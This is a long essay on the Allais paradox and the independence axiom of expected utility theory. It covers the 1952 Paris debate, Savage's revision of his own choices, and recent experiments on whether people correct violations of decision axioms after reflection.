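Mongin thinks these reasons alone support only the weak conclusion. Economists don't call people irrational for being more or less cautious, since either attitude can be consistent. By the same standard, giving extra weight to certainty is neither rational nor irrational.

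Mongin reaches the strong conclusion by attributing to Allais a view about rational people rather than rational choices. On this view, a rational person chooses by general rules that they are prepared to answer for. Suppose a woman's rule is to take a certain fortune whenever the alternative might leave her with nothing, and otherwise to take the highest average payoff. Under this rule, she should choose Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4, which pays 250,000 dollars on average, compared with 55,000 for Gamble 3. If she took Gamble 3 to satisfy independence, she would break her rule.

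This makes obeying the theory irrational for her only if being rational means following one's own rules, whatever they are. A defender of independence would say she should change the rule. The strong conclusion is therefore much harder to establish, but Allais didn't need it against opponents who claimed that the axioms followed from the idea of rationality itself. *Econometrica*'s *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des Postulats et Axiomes de l'Ecole Americaine* (1959) gave Allais's central thesis as the weak conclusion that a rational man need not maximize expected utility.

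### The Paris conference of 1952

Allais had argued with those opponents at a conference on risk in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage, Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Milton Friedman were among the Americans who defended expected utility theory. Their main critics were Allais and two other French economic engineers, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat.

Mongin's reading of the proceedings supports Allais's claim that hardly anyone defended the theory as a description of behavior. Early in the conference, Marschak distinguished the theory's descriptive use from its normative one, and said that it was "too rigid" for descriptive use. Savage presented his axioms as principles that nobody would want to violate deliberately, and claimed only that people sometimes act on them. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an explanation of real people's behavior, but said he would defend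 its normative interest. Allais was delighted, and said that the only question now was whether a rational man should follow the theory.

Friedman alone kept trying to discuss the theory as an empirical generalization, and his paper drew little comment.

In 1951, Marschak defended expected utility theory as a standard of reasonable choice by arguing that, under certain assumptions, someone who repeatedly maximizes expected utility will almost certainly do better in the long run than someone who follows another rule. Allais replied that most risky decisions are isolated events. His reply seems good for his own gambles, since nobody expects to be offered a guaranteed 500,000 dollars twice.

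Morlat offered a counterexample of his own during the discussion. The four options are labeled A to D here.

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 2% | 48% | 0 | 50% |
| C | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Morlat reported that many apparently reasonable people preferred A to B but D to C. They were alarmed by the increase in the risk of death from 1% in A to 2% in B, but the 49% risk in C and the 50% risk in D seemed much the same to them. C differs from A, and D from B, only in that a 48% chance of 1,000 francs has become a 48% chance of the guillotine. Under independence, making the same change to both options should not affect the preference between them. None of Morlat's options has a certain outcome, so the objection to independence doesn't depend entirely on the appeal of a sure thing,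 although a 1% risk of death is close to certain survival.

The proceedings contain nothing about Allais's gambles. He included them in a long memoir written that summer, after his more abstract arguments had failed to persuade Savage and Samuelson. The memoir appeared in the same 1953 volume as the proceedings, which is why many people believe that he presented the paradox at the conference. Guala, for example, describes him presenting his experiments there. He probably did show Savage the gambles privately over lunch, and Savage made choices that violated the theory.

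### Samuelson's defense of independence

The independence axiom looks suspicious from the standpoint of consumer economics. The value of one good often depends on what goes with it, as coffee may be worth more to someone who has sugar, so it would be absurd to require people to value each good independently of the others.

Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, replied that the prizes in a lottery cannot complement each other the way coffee and sugar do when people consume them together, because whoever wins one prize doesn't get the others.

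HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the point with two travel agencies, one offering a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London. Someone who prefers Paris might be tempted by London if that ticket came with vouchers for London theaters. But suppose both agencies offer some chance of getting the vouchers instead of a ticket. A person who gets the vouchers then has no trip to London for them to improve, so someone who prefers Paris should still choose the agency that offers it.

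At the conference, Samuelson put the argument in terms of events. Suppose one option gives lottery *p* if a coin lands heads and the other gives lottery *q*, while both give lottery *r* if it lands tails. The choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so someone choosing between them should think only about heads, and choose the first option if they prefer *p* to *q*.

Allais answered that Samuelson was judging the options as they would look after the toss. Before the toss, the person faces all the possibilities at once, and *r* may combine better with *p* than with *q*. Samuelson's point about exclusive prizes doesn't rule this out, because the complementarity Allais had in mind was between chances, not prizes.

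Samuelson therefore needed a further premise, that a rational person chooses before an event as they would choose after it. The premise has some force. Suppose a person whose preferences in Allais's problems violate the theory learns that the 89% chance has not come up. In both problems, they now face the same choice between 500,000 dollars and the ticket described earlier. If they choose the same option both times, they go against their earlier preference in one of the problems. They could reply that the risks they have already run still matter to them. Later theorists turned Samuelson's reasoning into formal principles about choice over time, and Mark Machina argued in 1989 that not all of these principles were sound.

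Mongin finds another gap in Samuelson's argument. Independence concerns lotteries with stated probabilities and does not require both options to give *r* on the same side of the coin. One could give *p* on heads and *r* on tails, while the other gives *r* on heads and *q* on tails. The probabilities are unchanged, but the choice now makes a difference on both sides. Samuelson would first have to rearrange the second option, which assumes that the person cares only about the probabilities of the outcomes. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this assumption the reduction principle, and suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage could shift from independence to reduction and transitivity. Someone who accepts Samuelson's reasoning about heads and tails can still reject independence by giving up either reduction or transitivity.

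### Did the theory's defenders retreat?

Some historians say that economists first proposed expected utility theory as a description, then defended it as a norm when Allais produced his counterexamples. Guala writes that economists had read the theory mainly as a description before the Paris conference, and that the paradox caused a major shift in how they interpreted it. He compares the normative defense to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called "monster-barring", in which mathematicians protected a theorem about polyhedra by declaring that solids contradicting it were not really polyhedra. Jallais and colleagues write that Savage moved from a descriptive to a normative understanding after Allais tested him.

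The dates don't fit this story. Guala himself credits Marschak with a normative interpretation in 1950, and Jallais and colleagues cite Marschak's 1951 statement that norms are a matter of logic. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) uses letters from 1950 to show how Samuelson came to accept the theory. In spring 1950, Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but by 1952 he was a firm supporter. According to Jallais and colleagues, Savage won him over by arguing that a person who violates independence can end up betting against themselves and losing money. Savage made this normative argument two years before the conference.

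In 1948 Savage and Friedman used the theory to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) recounts that Samuelson was unimpressed and remarked that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal. By 1954 Savage was defending the theory mainly as a norm. But Moscati finds that the letters of 1950 had already led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting it, and Savage's conference paper, which he gave before Allais's gambles were in circulation, leaned toward the normative reading. Mongin and Moscati therefore have the better case when they argue that Allais attacked the theory as a norm because its defenders were already presenting it as one.

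Guala's comparison with monster-barring still points to a real danger. If rationality means obeying the axioms, the Allais pattern is irrational by definition, and nobody can distinguish a person who has made a mistake from one who has a good reason to disagree. Morgenstern and the economist Yakov Amihud later argued more modestly that violating the axioms is irrational only for people who have accepted them. Allais replied that this left his original question open: whether a rational person should accept the axioms.

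## Savage's revision of his own choice

Savage had already accepted the axioms when Allais showed him the gambles in 1952, but he chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. In his book two years later, he admitted that he still felt drawn to those choices. He advised readers who did not feel this attraction to try other prizes and probabilities until they found an example in which they did.

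Savage also said that if someone thinks a choice through and still has preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle, they must abandon or modify the principle, because such a conflict is "intolerable in a normative theory". Bernoulli had given up the rule of maximizing average winnings for a similar reason. Savage thought deduction would rarely settle these cases, so a person would have to reflect on each one and decide whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. Mongin identifies this procedure as "reflective equilibrium", a method in moral philosophy of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they agree.

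### The hundred tickets

Savage noticed that a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to win, could produce all four gambles. The table gives the prizes in dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

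The odds are the same as before. Gamble 2, for example, pays 2,500,000 dollars on ten tickets, 500,000 on 89 and nothing on one. Savage's reasoning went roughly as follows, with the basis for each step in brackets:

1. If the draw is one of tickets 12–100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4 (from the table).
2. Those tickets should therefore not affect either choice (the sure-thing principle).
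3. On tickets 1–11, Gamble 3 is the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is the same as Gamble 2 (from the table).
4. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would rather have 500,000 dollars outright or a 10/11 chance of 2,500,000 (logic).
5. He would rather have the 500,000 dollars (taste).
6. He therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 (logic).

So Savage kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Someone who prefers the 10/11 chance should keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage claimed "universality, or objectivity" only for the conclusion that both choices depend on the same question. He called his answer to that question "purely personal taste".

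The sure-thing principle is not a truth of logic, but it is more than a matter of taste. Savage called it "extralogical", though he thought that hardly any other principle of this kind finds such ready acceptance. Allais disputed the principle. He thought tickets 12–100 do matter, because they determine whether 500,000 dollars is certain or unlikely. The ticket argument would therefore be circular as a proof that Allais was wrong, but Savage was using it to check whether the principle still seemed right to him in the case that had caused trouble for it, and he found that it did.

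### In what sense was it an error?

Savage wrote that in reversing his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 he had "corrected an error". He acknowledged that preferences are entirely subjective and in one sense can't be mistaken, but said that in "a different, more subtle sense they can be". He didn't define this sense but gave an example.

A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. With a radio it would cost $2,228.41, and the difference seems so small that he is tempted to order the radio. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. He certainly wouldn't, so he concludes that he has made an error.

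In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) suggest that the same psychological mechanism operates in both cases. A difference feels smaller when the amounts are large. An extra 93.85 dollars seems like little on top of 2,000 dollars but a lot on its own. Similarly, raising the chance of getting nothing from 89% to 90% seems minor, while raising it from 0% to 1% seems serious.

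This explains why people judge the same difference in two ways, but not which judgment is wrong. The man could equally decide he had been too stingy about radios and order one. Dietrich and colleagues point out that economists often attribute people's extreme caution over small gambles to an excessive sensitivity to small sums. If that is right, the man's second thought might be the mistaken one. The inconsistency shows only that he should give up one of the two judgments.

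The radio example also differs from the gambles. Buying the radio leaves the man with a car, a radio and $2,228.41 less, no matter how he thinks about the purchase. But Savage's table specifies which tickets win which prizes in each gamble, a detail Allais had left open.

### Why trust the ticket table?

According to Mongin, Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other arrangements of the tickets fit the odds just as well. For example, Gamble 4 could pay its prize on the last ten tickets.

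| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble 4, rearranged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500,000 |

Now only tickets 12–90 make no difference in either problem, and removing them doesn't leave two identical problems. So the sure-thing principle alone no longer rules out choosing Gambles 1 and 4. Mongin therefore calls Savage's reasoning specious.

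That seems too harsh. Both versions of Gamble 4 give a 10% chance of $2,500,000, so anyone who cares only about the odds should find them equally good. If they prefer Gamble 3 to the original version, then by transitivity they should also prefer it to the rearranged one. Hagen's objection applies only to people who care how the two gambles' prizes line up across tickets, perhaps because they would hate to learn that their ticket would have won under the other gamble. Allais adopted the objection in 1979, but it fits awkwardly with his own examples, which describe the options only by their odds.

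It is harder to say why Savage should trust the preference he formed while thinking about tickets 1–11. Dietrich and colleagues find no ordinary mistake in his first choice. He could see the prizes and probabilities, made no error in reasoning, and didn't act against his better judgment. At most, he failed to notice how his choice between Gambles 3 and 4 related to how he would compare them on the assumption that one of tickets 1–11 would be drawn. But someone who considers only those eleven tickets can likewise fail to notice that Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune and Gamble 3 does not.

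One argument for the ticket table is that it contains more information than the odds, since anyone can work out the odds from the table but not the reverse. However, this is a reason to look at the whole table, including the column that Savage set aside.

Dietrich and colleagues think Savage trusted the ticket description because it matched his theory. He had built the theory from acts, states and consequences, and derived probabilities from preferences among acts. It was natural for him to identify with preferences he formed while thinking in those terms. This makes his confidence understandable, but gives someone who doesn't already accept the theory little reason to share it.

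### Policing choices and predicting them

Savage wanted to use his axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", but also to reduce hard decisions to easier ones where possible. He did both here. He used the axioms to see that his choices conflicted, and the tickets to replace two difficult choices with one easier one.

Savage compared the cruder, predictive use of the axioms to the way we use logic to predict beliefs. We can often expect people to believe what follows from their other beliefs, but only up to a point. Anyone who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of π. People similarly violate the theory's axioms about choice, sometimes through an obvious slip and sometimes in ways that only a long calculation would reveal. Savage said it was easy to observe that many of the theory's predictions about economic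 behavior were false.

He also saw how easily a defender could protect the theory from such evidence. Suppose a pilot risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. If he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt serves as advertising, and the theory can accommodate it. If he needs to prove his courage to himself, the theory can still accommodate the stunt, but less convincingly. Savage thought there was no firm rule for when such reinterpretations become illegitimate.

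Savage understood the axioms as well as anyone and had publicly defended them, yet he violated them as soon as he saw the gambles. One person's choices can't show how common this is, but they do show that accepting the axioms doesn't guarantee following them. To predict that people who accept the axioms will follow them, we also have to assume something about how they will look at the problem when they choose.

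### Can people reason their way to consistency?

In a 2013 book, the philosopher John Broome complained that many writers on rationality describe what rationality requires and then consider their job finished. They seem to assume that a person who believes in a requirement can reason their way into meeting it, but Broome doubted this.

As Dietrich and colleagues explain, Broome treats a requirement of rationality as a restriction on which beliefs, preferences and intentions a person has at the same time. Reasoning is a conscious process in which a person forms a new attitude from existing ones by following a rule that seems right to them. Someone might think, "Rather tea than coffee. Just as well coffee as cocoa. So, rather tea than cocoa." They are thinking about drinks and need not have any view about what rationality requires.

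Reasoning from a belief about rationality faces several obstacles. A person can believe that their preferences ought to satisfy some condition without having a rule they could follow to satisfy it. They might conclude that rationality requires them to prefer Gamble 3, but it is doubtful that anyone can form a preference just by intending to. Reasoning in Broome's sense also can only add attitudes, whereas becoming consistent often requires losing one.

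Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's change of mind in four stages to show how he could have avoided these obstacles:

1. Savage starts with the preferences he formed automatically when he saw the odds, including a preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. He looks at the tickets. Assuming that the draw is one of tickets 1–11, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3. Assuming that it is one of tickets 12–100, he finds Gambles 3 and 4 equally good, because both pay nothing. He also recognizes that the draw might be one of tickets 1–11.
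3. He combines these attitudes by a rule that seems right to him: if he prefers Gamble 3 in one possible case and is indifferent in the other, then rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
4. He now has two contradictory preferences, and the old one disappears without his reasoning it away.

Savage didn't describe the last stage when he discussed the gambles. Dietrich and colleagues base it on his account of noticing a cycle in his preferences and finding that at least one of them was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

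On this reconstruction, Savage applies a rule directly to the gambles. He never reasons from the belief that rationality requires him to obey the sure-thing principle, so he avoids Broome's objection. This convincingly explains how someone could come to satisfy the principle, but a page of recollection isn't enough to establish that Savage's mind worked this way.

It also relies heavily on the final stage, which isn't reasoning. Savage reasoned his way to the preference for Gamble 3, but that gives it no special authority, because one of his premises was a preference that came to him automatically when he looked at tickets 1–11. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the preference for Gamble 4 gave way because Savage approved of the ticket description. Another person might agree with every step and then find that the preference for Gamble 3 fades instead. Even if they gave up Gamble 4, they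 might want it again the next time they saw the odds.

### Shafer's objection

Talk of correcting an error suggests that Savage had a true preference for Gamble 3 all along and had failed to express it. Shafer thinks that experiments have refuted the assumptions behind Savage's normative argument. He proposes instead that people construct their preferences and probabilities as they think about a decision.

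In Shafer's view, people also construct the "small worlds" in which they make decisions. Savage used this term for the simplified problems to which people confine their attention. He thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to try to choose a single policy for one's whole life, covering every contingency, and said that people couldn't even plan a picnic that way. They have to work with small worlds, but he couldn't state general criteria for selecting them and suspected that the selection depended on judgment and experience.

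Shafer concludes that an expected utility analysis is only an argument by analogy. It compares a person's decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and in some cases a different kind of argument is better.

Allais's problems are already games of chance, so the analogy is as close as it could be. The objection is stronger against using the theory for a decision like choosing a career, where nobody has stated the odds or listed all the outcomes. But the idea that people construct their preferences still changes how we should describe Savage's reversal. He formed one preference when he looked at the odds and another when he looked at the tickets, so it may be more accurate to say that he made up his mind than that he corrected an error.

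A defender of Savage could reply that people who construct their preferences still have to make them consistent, and that the axioms can help them do so even if they didn't have a complete set of preferences beforehand. This is a reasonable defense of the axioms as a tool. But if no true preference exists beforehand, a cautious person who decides to give special weight to certainty isn't getting their own preferences wrong. The defender would need to show that such a person has reason to construct different ones.

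### Savage's private response to Ellsberg

Savage had another chance to apply his test for abandoning a principle with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Ellsberg wrote in 1961 that he had tried his examples on Savage in February 1958, and that Savage was among those who deliberately violated the axioms. Savage never denied this in his published work or in their surviving letters.

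In one way this conflict is harder to resolve than Allais's. Savage changed his mind about Allais's gambles after he saw from a new description that the options in each problem had the same result on most of the tickets. Ellsberg's bets are defined by the color of the ball, so the shared result on yellow is visible from the start. A person who still violates the sure-thing principle is less likely to have overlooked that shared result.

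In March 1962 Savage wrote privately to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who also understood probability as personal belief, that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. He added that he found it very difficult to clear his own head on the subject. Two months later he wrote to William Fellner, a Yale economist who had made a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas were not a step forward for his own normative purposes.

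Fellner replied that many intelligent people feel differently about betting on a controversial judgment and betting on known odds, even after hearing both sides. He thought it arbitrary to deny them the right to feel this way. In June 1963 Savage answered that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though still almost the best he knew how to propose. He didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the arbitrary assumption, Savage replied that he hoped he would not be blind to a better system if one came along.

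This standard is more lenient than the one in his book, which required a person to abandon or modify a principle if a conflict with it survived thorough deliberation. In the letters, he was willing to keep an unsatisfactory principle until someone produced a better mathematical theory. The letters don't show whether his own violations survived careful reflection, and he was then busy persuading statisticians to use personal probabilities. The lack of a better theory gave Savage good reason to keep working with the one he had, but it is a much weaker reason to tell someone who has thought carefully about Ellsberg's bets that their preferences are mistaken.

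## Whether people accept the axioms on reflection

Savage and Allais both appealed to what a reasonable person would think after careful reflection. But Savage's evidence was mostly his own change of mind, and Allais's survey recorded only first answers. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a definition of rationality that lets experimenters look for better evidence. He called behavior rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Suppose a woman chooses Gambles 1 and 4, then learns how these choices conflict with independence. If she is embarrassed and wants to change one of them, her behavior was irrational by her own standard. If she is content with both, her behavior was rational for her, though the same choices might be irrational for someone else.

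Under this definition, researchers have to observe both whether people violate the axioms and what they do once they know they have. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that if people revise their choices, teaching them expected utility theory might get them to follow it, but if they don't, the theory may be the wrong standard. Gilboa thought teaching was worth trying. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote him as saying that economists can either make their theories more realistic or "go out and preach our classical theories".

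One obvious objection to Gilboa's definition of rationality is that someone who can't follow the explanation of an axiom, and so sees no reason to change their choices, counts as rational in the same way as someone who has considered the axiom and rejected it. Gilboa describes such a person and accepts this result. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether explaining the axiom persuades people, but it is a serious problem if the aim is to find out whether the axiom is a good one. Another problem is that when people change their choices only to please the experimenter, the definition counts their original behavior as irrational.

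### The first experiments

Defenders of the axioms in the 1960s commonly blamed violations on misunderstanding, and expected reasonable people to comply once the axioms were properly explained (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026, *Reconsidering mistakes*). Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this in 1968 on business executives. He gave them decisions likely to produce violations, discussed the violations with them in interviews, and let them change their answers. The executives moved toward the axioms, but the discussions had no fixed script, and the executives may simply have been agreeing with an expert.

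In 1974, Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead. Participants answered a version of Allais's problems, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. Those who had followed the sure-thing principle therefore read Allais's argument against it. Few of the 29 participants changed their minds, and violating the principle was still the most common pattern afterward. Many economists took this as evidence that the violations reflected real preferences. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

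In the same year, Herbert Moskowitz gave people problems modeled on Allais's and Morlat's, along with arguments for and against following independence. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson instead asked people to rate general rules from 0 to 10 without considering a particular decision. This measured a rule's appeal separately from its application. But the researchers didn't ask people to compare their ratings with their choices, so they couldn't tell whether someone who rated independence highly and then violated it would rather give up the rule or the choice.

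### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck designed an experiment to answer that question, with 110 participants who were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw a series of rules, explained with colored circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. One decision from the experiment would determine each person's payment, so participants had a reason to accept only rules they trusted.

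Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence, transitivity and the avoidance of dominated lotteries. Six others were "control" rules that reversed them. Under reversed transitivity, for example, a person who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. The control rules were meant to identify people who would agree to anything. On average, participants accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. They accepted independence 83% of the time and its reversal 14% of the time.

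Participants then chose between lotteries that had produced many violations in earlier experiments. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once. Finally, they saw the rule next to the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

The table shows what happened to violations of independence and of its reversed version among people who had accepted the rule they violated. It includes a later online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence. The percentages are shares of violations, and one person could violate independence up to three times.

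| | Violations | Left in conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reversed rule, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Across all six axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, as Savage had said of his own. They assume that the later choices better reflect what people want because people have more information by then. If people construct their preferences as they go, as Shafer argues, the later choices may only show what they settled on after seeing the problem presented in this way.

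The figures for independence are less favorable to Savage than the overall figures. In the laboratory, participants resolved conflicts in favor of the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it, but they left almost half of the conflicts unresolved. Fatigue probably explains some of these, since in a version of the experiment where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. Other participants may have seen nothing to resolve. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) for the view that a person can like a rule in general and make an exception in a particular case without having to abandon either.

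The online results give Savage less support. When people violated the reversed rule, they changed their choices to fit it as often as they did for independence. Nobody has a good reason to follow the reversed rule, so at least some of these changes must come from inattention or a willingness to go along with whatever rule is shown. It is hard to know how many of the changes in favor of independence have the same causes.

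### Do people correct some axioms and not others?

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the data in January 2026. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated each violation as a separate observation, although many came from the same person, and had given more weight to axioms with more questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and compared each axiom with its own reversed version. People were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard axiom only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

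Despite its name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different rule from the independence axiom. It requires that someone who chooses *p* from *p*, *q* and *r* should also choose *p* when only *p* and *q* are available. Bayle and colleagues tested this rule in an online experiment with 451 Americans, 78% of whom accepted it. Those who accepted and violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. This statistically significant difference supports the claim that people regard some violations of the rule as mistakes. But they left most of their violations uncorrected, and 51% of participants also accepted the reversed rule, so at least 29% must have accepted two rules that contradict each other. Accepting a rule in an online experiment seems to be a weak sign of commitment to it.

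Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for the independence axiom, and suggest that people who violate it are rejecting it as a norm. The data don't support that conclusion, because people who leave a conflict unresolved still want the rule to choose for them, which would be odd if they rejected it.

Another explanation they offer is that independence is too complicated. To see that two choices violate it, a person has to recognize that one pair of lotteries is the other pair with each lottery mixed with the same third lottery. Transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives require no such step.

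The results for dominance support the explanation from complexity. In the laboratory, 90% of participants accepted the rule against choosing dominated lotteries, more than accepted any other axiom. Yet 85% of those who accepted it went on to violate it, and they corrected only 29% of their violations, an even lower share than for independence. Allais himself included this rule in his definition of rationality, and few people would defend choosing a lottery that is plainly worse. If a low rate of correction showed that people reject an axiom, it would show that they reject dominance too. More likely, many of them didn't see what was wrong with their choices.

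### Arguing with people about their choices

An experimenter can reduce this difficulty by explaining how the axiom applies to the choices a person has just made. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) ran a larger version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, with 147 people choosing between lotteries for real money. They displayed the two main problems as strips of 100 numbered tickets, much as Savage had done. In each problem, tickets 26 to 100 gave the same prize whichever lottery the person chose.

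At first, 60 people (41%) violated the sure-thing principle. They divided fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its opposite, which is to take the risk in the first problem and play safe in the second. Each person then saw their own choices with an argument against them, written by Allais for those who had obeyed the principle and by Savage for those who had violated it, and chose again.

Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 violators to obey the principle. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it began to violate it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number of violations rose from 60 to 61. The kind of violation changed, however, and after the arguments 50 people chose in the Allais pattern and only 11 in the opposite one. This makes sense if people were responding to reasons, because there is a well-known case for the Allais pattern and nobody seems to have proposed one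 for its opposite.

Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that violating the principle can be reasonable. They also consider his argument more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from obeying the principle to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. However, many more people had the chance to move toward Allais, and neither argument was clearly better at changing minds. All 87 people who obeyed the principle read Allais's argument, and 36% of them switched to his pattern. The published counts imply that at most 42 people started with the Allais pattern and then read Savage's argument, so at least 38% of them switched to obeying the principle.

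Other researchers have let people reconsider their choices without giving them an argument or a rule. Herweg and colleagues report that people who revisit their earlier choices tend to become more consistent with expected utility theory. In a survey about retirement savings, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people to make the same decision in several forms that independence treats as equivalent. People who saw their conflicting answers together tended to revise them toward what the axiom requires. This result supports Savage, and deference to a rule can't easily explain it because the researchers never stated the axiom.

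### Why the results differ

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the axioms look more attractive than they are. The control rules might make any sensible rule seem appealing by comparison. The colored circles also give people no reason to object to a rule, because people can't see from them that following it might cost someone a guaranteed fortune or leave them with painful regret. And only people who had accepted a rule got the chance to reconsider their violations of it.

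Their own experiment, first described in a 2024 paper, changed all of this. They left out the control rules and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won with the other option. At the end, everyone, including people who had declined the assistant, could reconsider all their choices.

An experiment in Bonn tested four axioms on 237 people. The four included branch independence but not independence itself. Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, replacing it with a different shared payoff should not change which lottery a person prefers. The Allais pattern violates this condition because Allais's two problems differ only in what the shared 89% chance pays.

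Only 40% of the participants in Bonn accepted branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and changing their choices to fit, and intentional if the person ends up declining the axiom and still violating it. By this measure, 91% of the clear-cut violations of branch independence were intentional, as were about 70% of those for all four axioms together. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants corrected 55% of their violations of branch independence and never dropped the axiom while keeping their choices. The difference is striking, although Nielsen and Rehbeck's result comes from only 22 violations.

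Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

Leaving people who never accepted an axiom out of the count removes those most likely to reject it on principle. But including them means that someone who declined the assistant, violated the axiom and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person may decline a rule they agree with because they expect to reach the same answer on their own. Rejection is most convincing when people first accepted an axiom and then withdrew their acceptance after seeing what it meant for their choices. These cases made up about 29% of the violations that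 Herweg and colleagues call intentional.

Whether people judge an abstract rule or a concrete argument probably matters as well. A person who judges a rule in the abstract can't bend it to suit a particular case, but may not realize what they are agreeing to. With a concrete argument, they can see what they would give up by following the rule, but they may give too much weight to whatever feature stands out in the argument. Savage used both when he checked his principle against Allais's gambles. Humphrey and Kruse recommend an experiment that compares the two approaches directly.

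Deference to the experimenter is harder to measure. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules provide a rough check. The share of people who accepted them ranged from about 10% in the laboratory to 51% in Bayle and colleagues' online replication. Humphrey and Kruse cite an unpublished experiment by Kruse in which some people read only the argument against their choice and others read the arguments on both sides. The two groups were about equally likely to switch, which suggests that the people who read only one argument weren't simply obeying it.

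### Accepting a rule and following it

On one point the experiments agree. People who accept an axiom are about as likely to violate it as people who don't.

| Experiment | Violations by those who accepted the axiom | Violations by those who declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, six axioms | 30% | 24% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, independence, online | 42% | 39% |
| Bayle and colleagues, irrelevant alternatives | 18% | 19% |
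| Herweg and colleagues, four axioms | 41% | 39% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. This matters for predicting behavior from a norm, because such a prediction needs a premise like "people rarely violate principles they accept". Here people often violated principles they accepted, and accepting them made no visible difference. The researchers chose lotteries that were likely to cause violations, so violations may be less common in ordinary life. But this doesn't explain why people who accepted an axiom violated it no less often than people who declined it.

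The link may be stronger after people have seen their violations, since some then change their choices. But the experiments lasted only about 15 to 90 minutes, and the revised choices concerned problems people had just discussed or reviewed. The experiments therefore don't show whether anyone would follow the axiom in a new problem a week later.

### What acceptance can show about correctness

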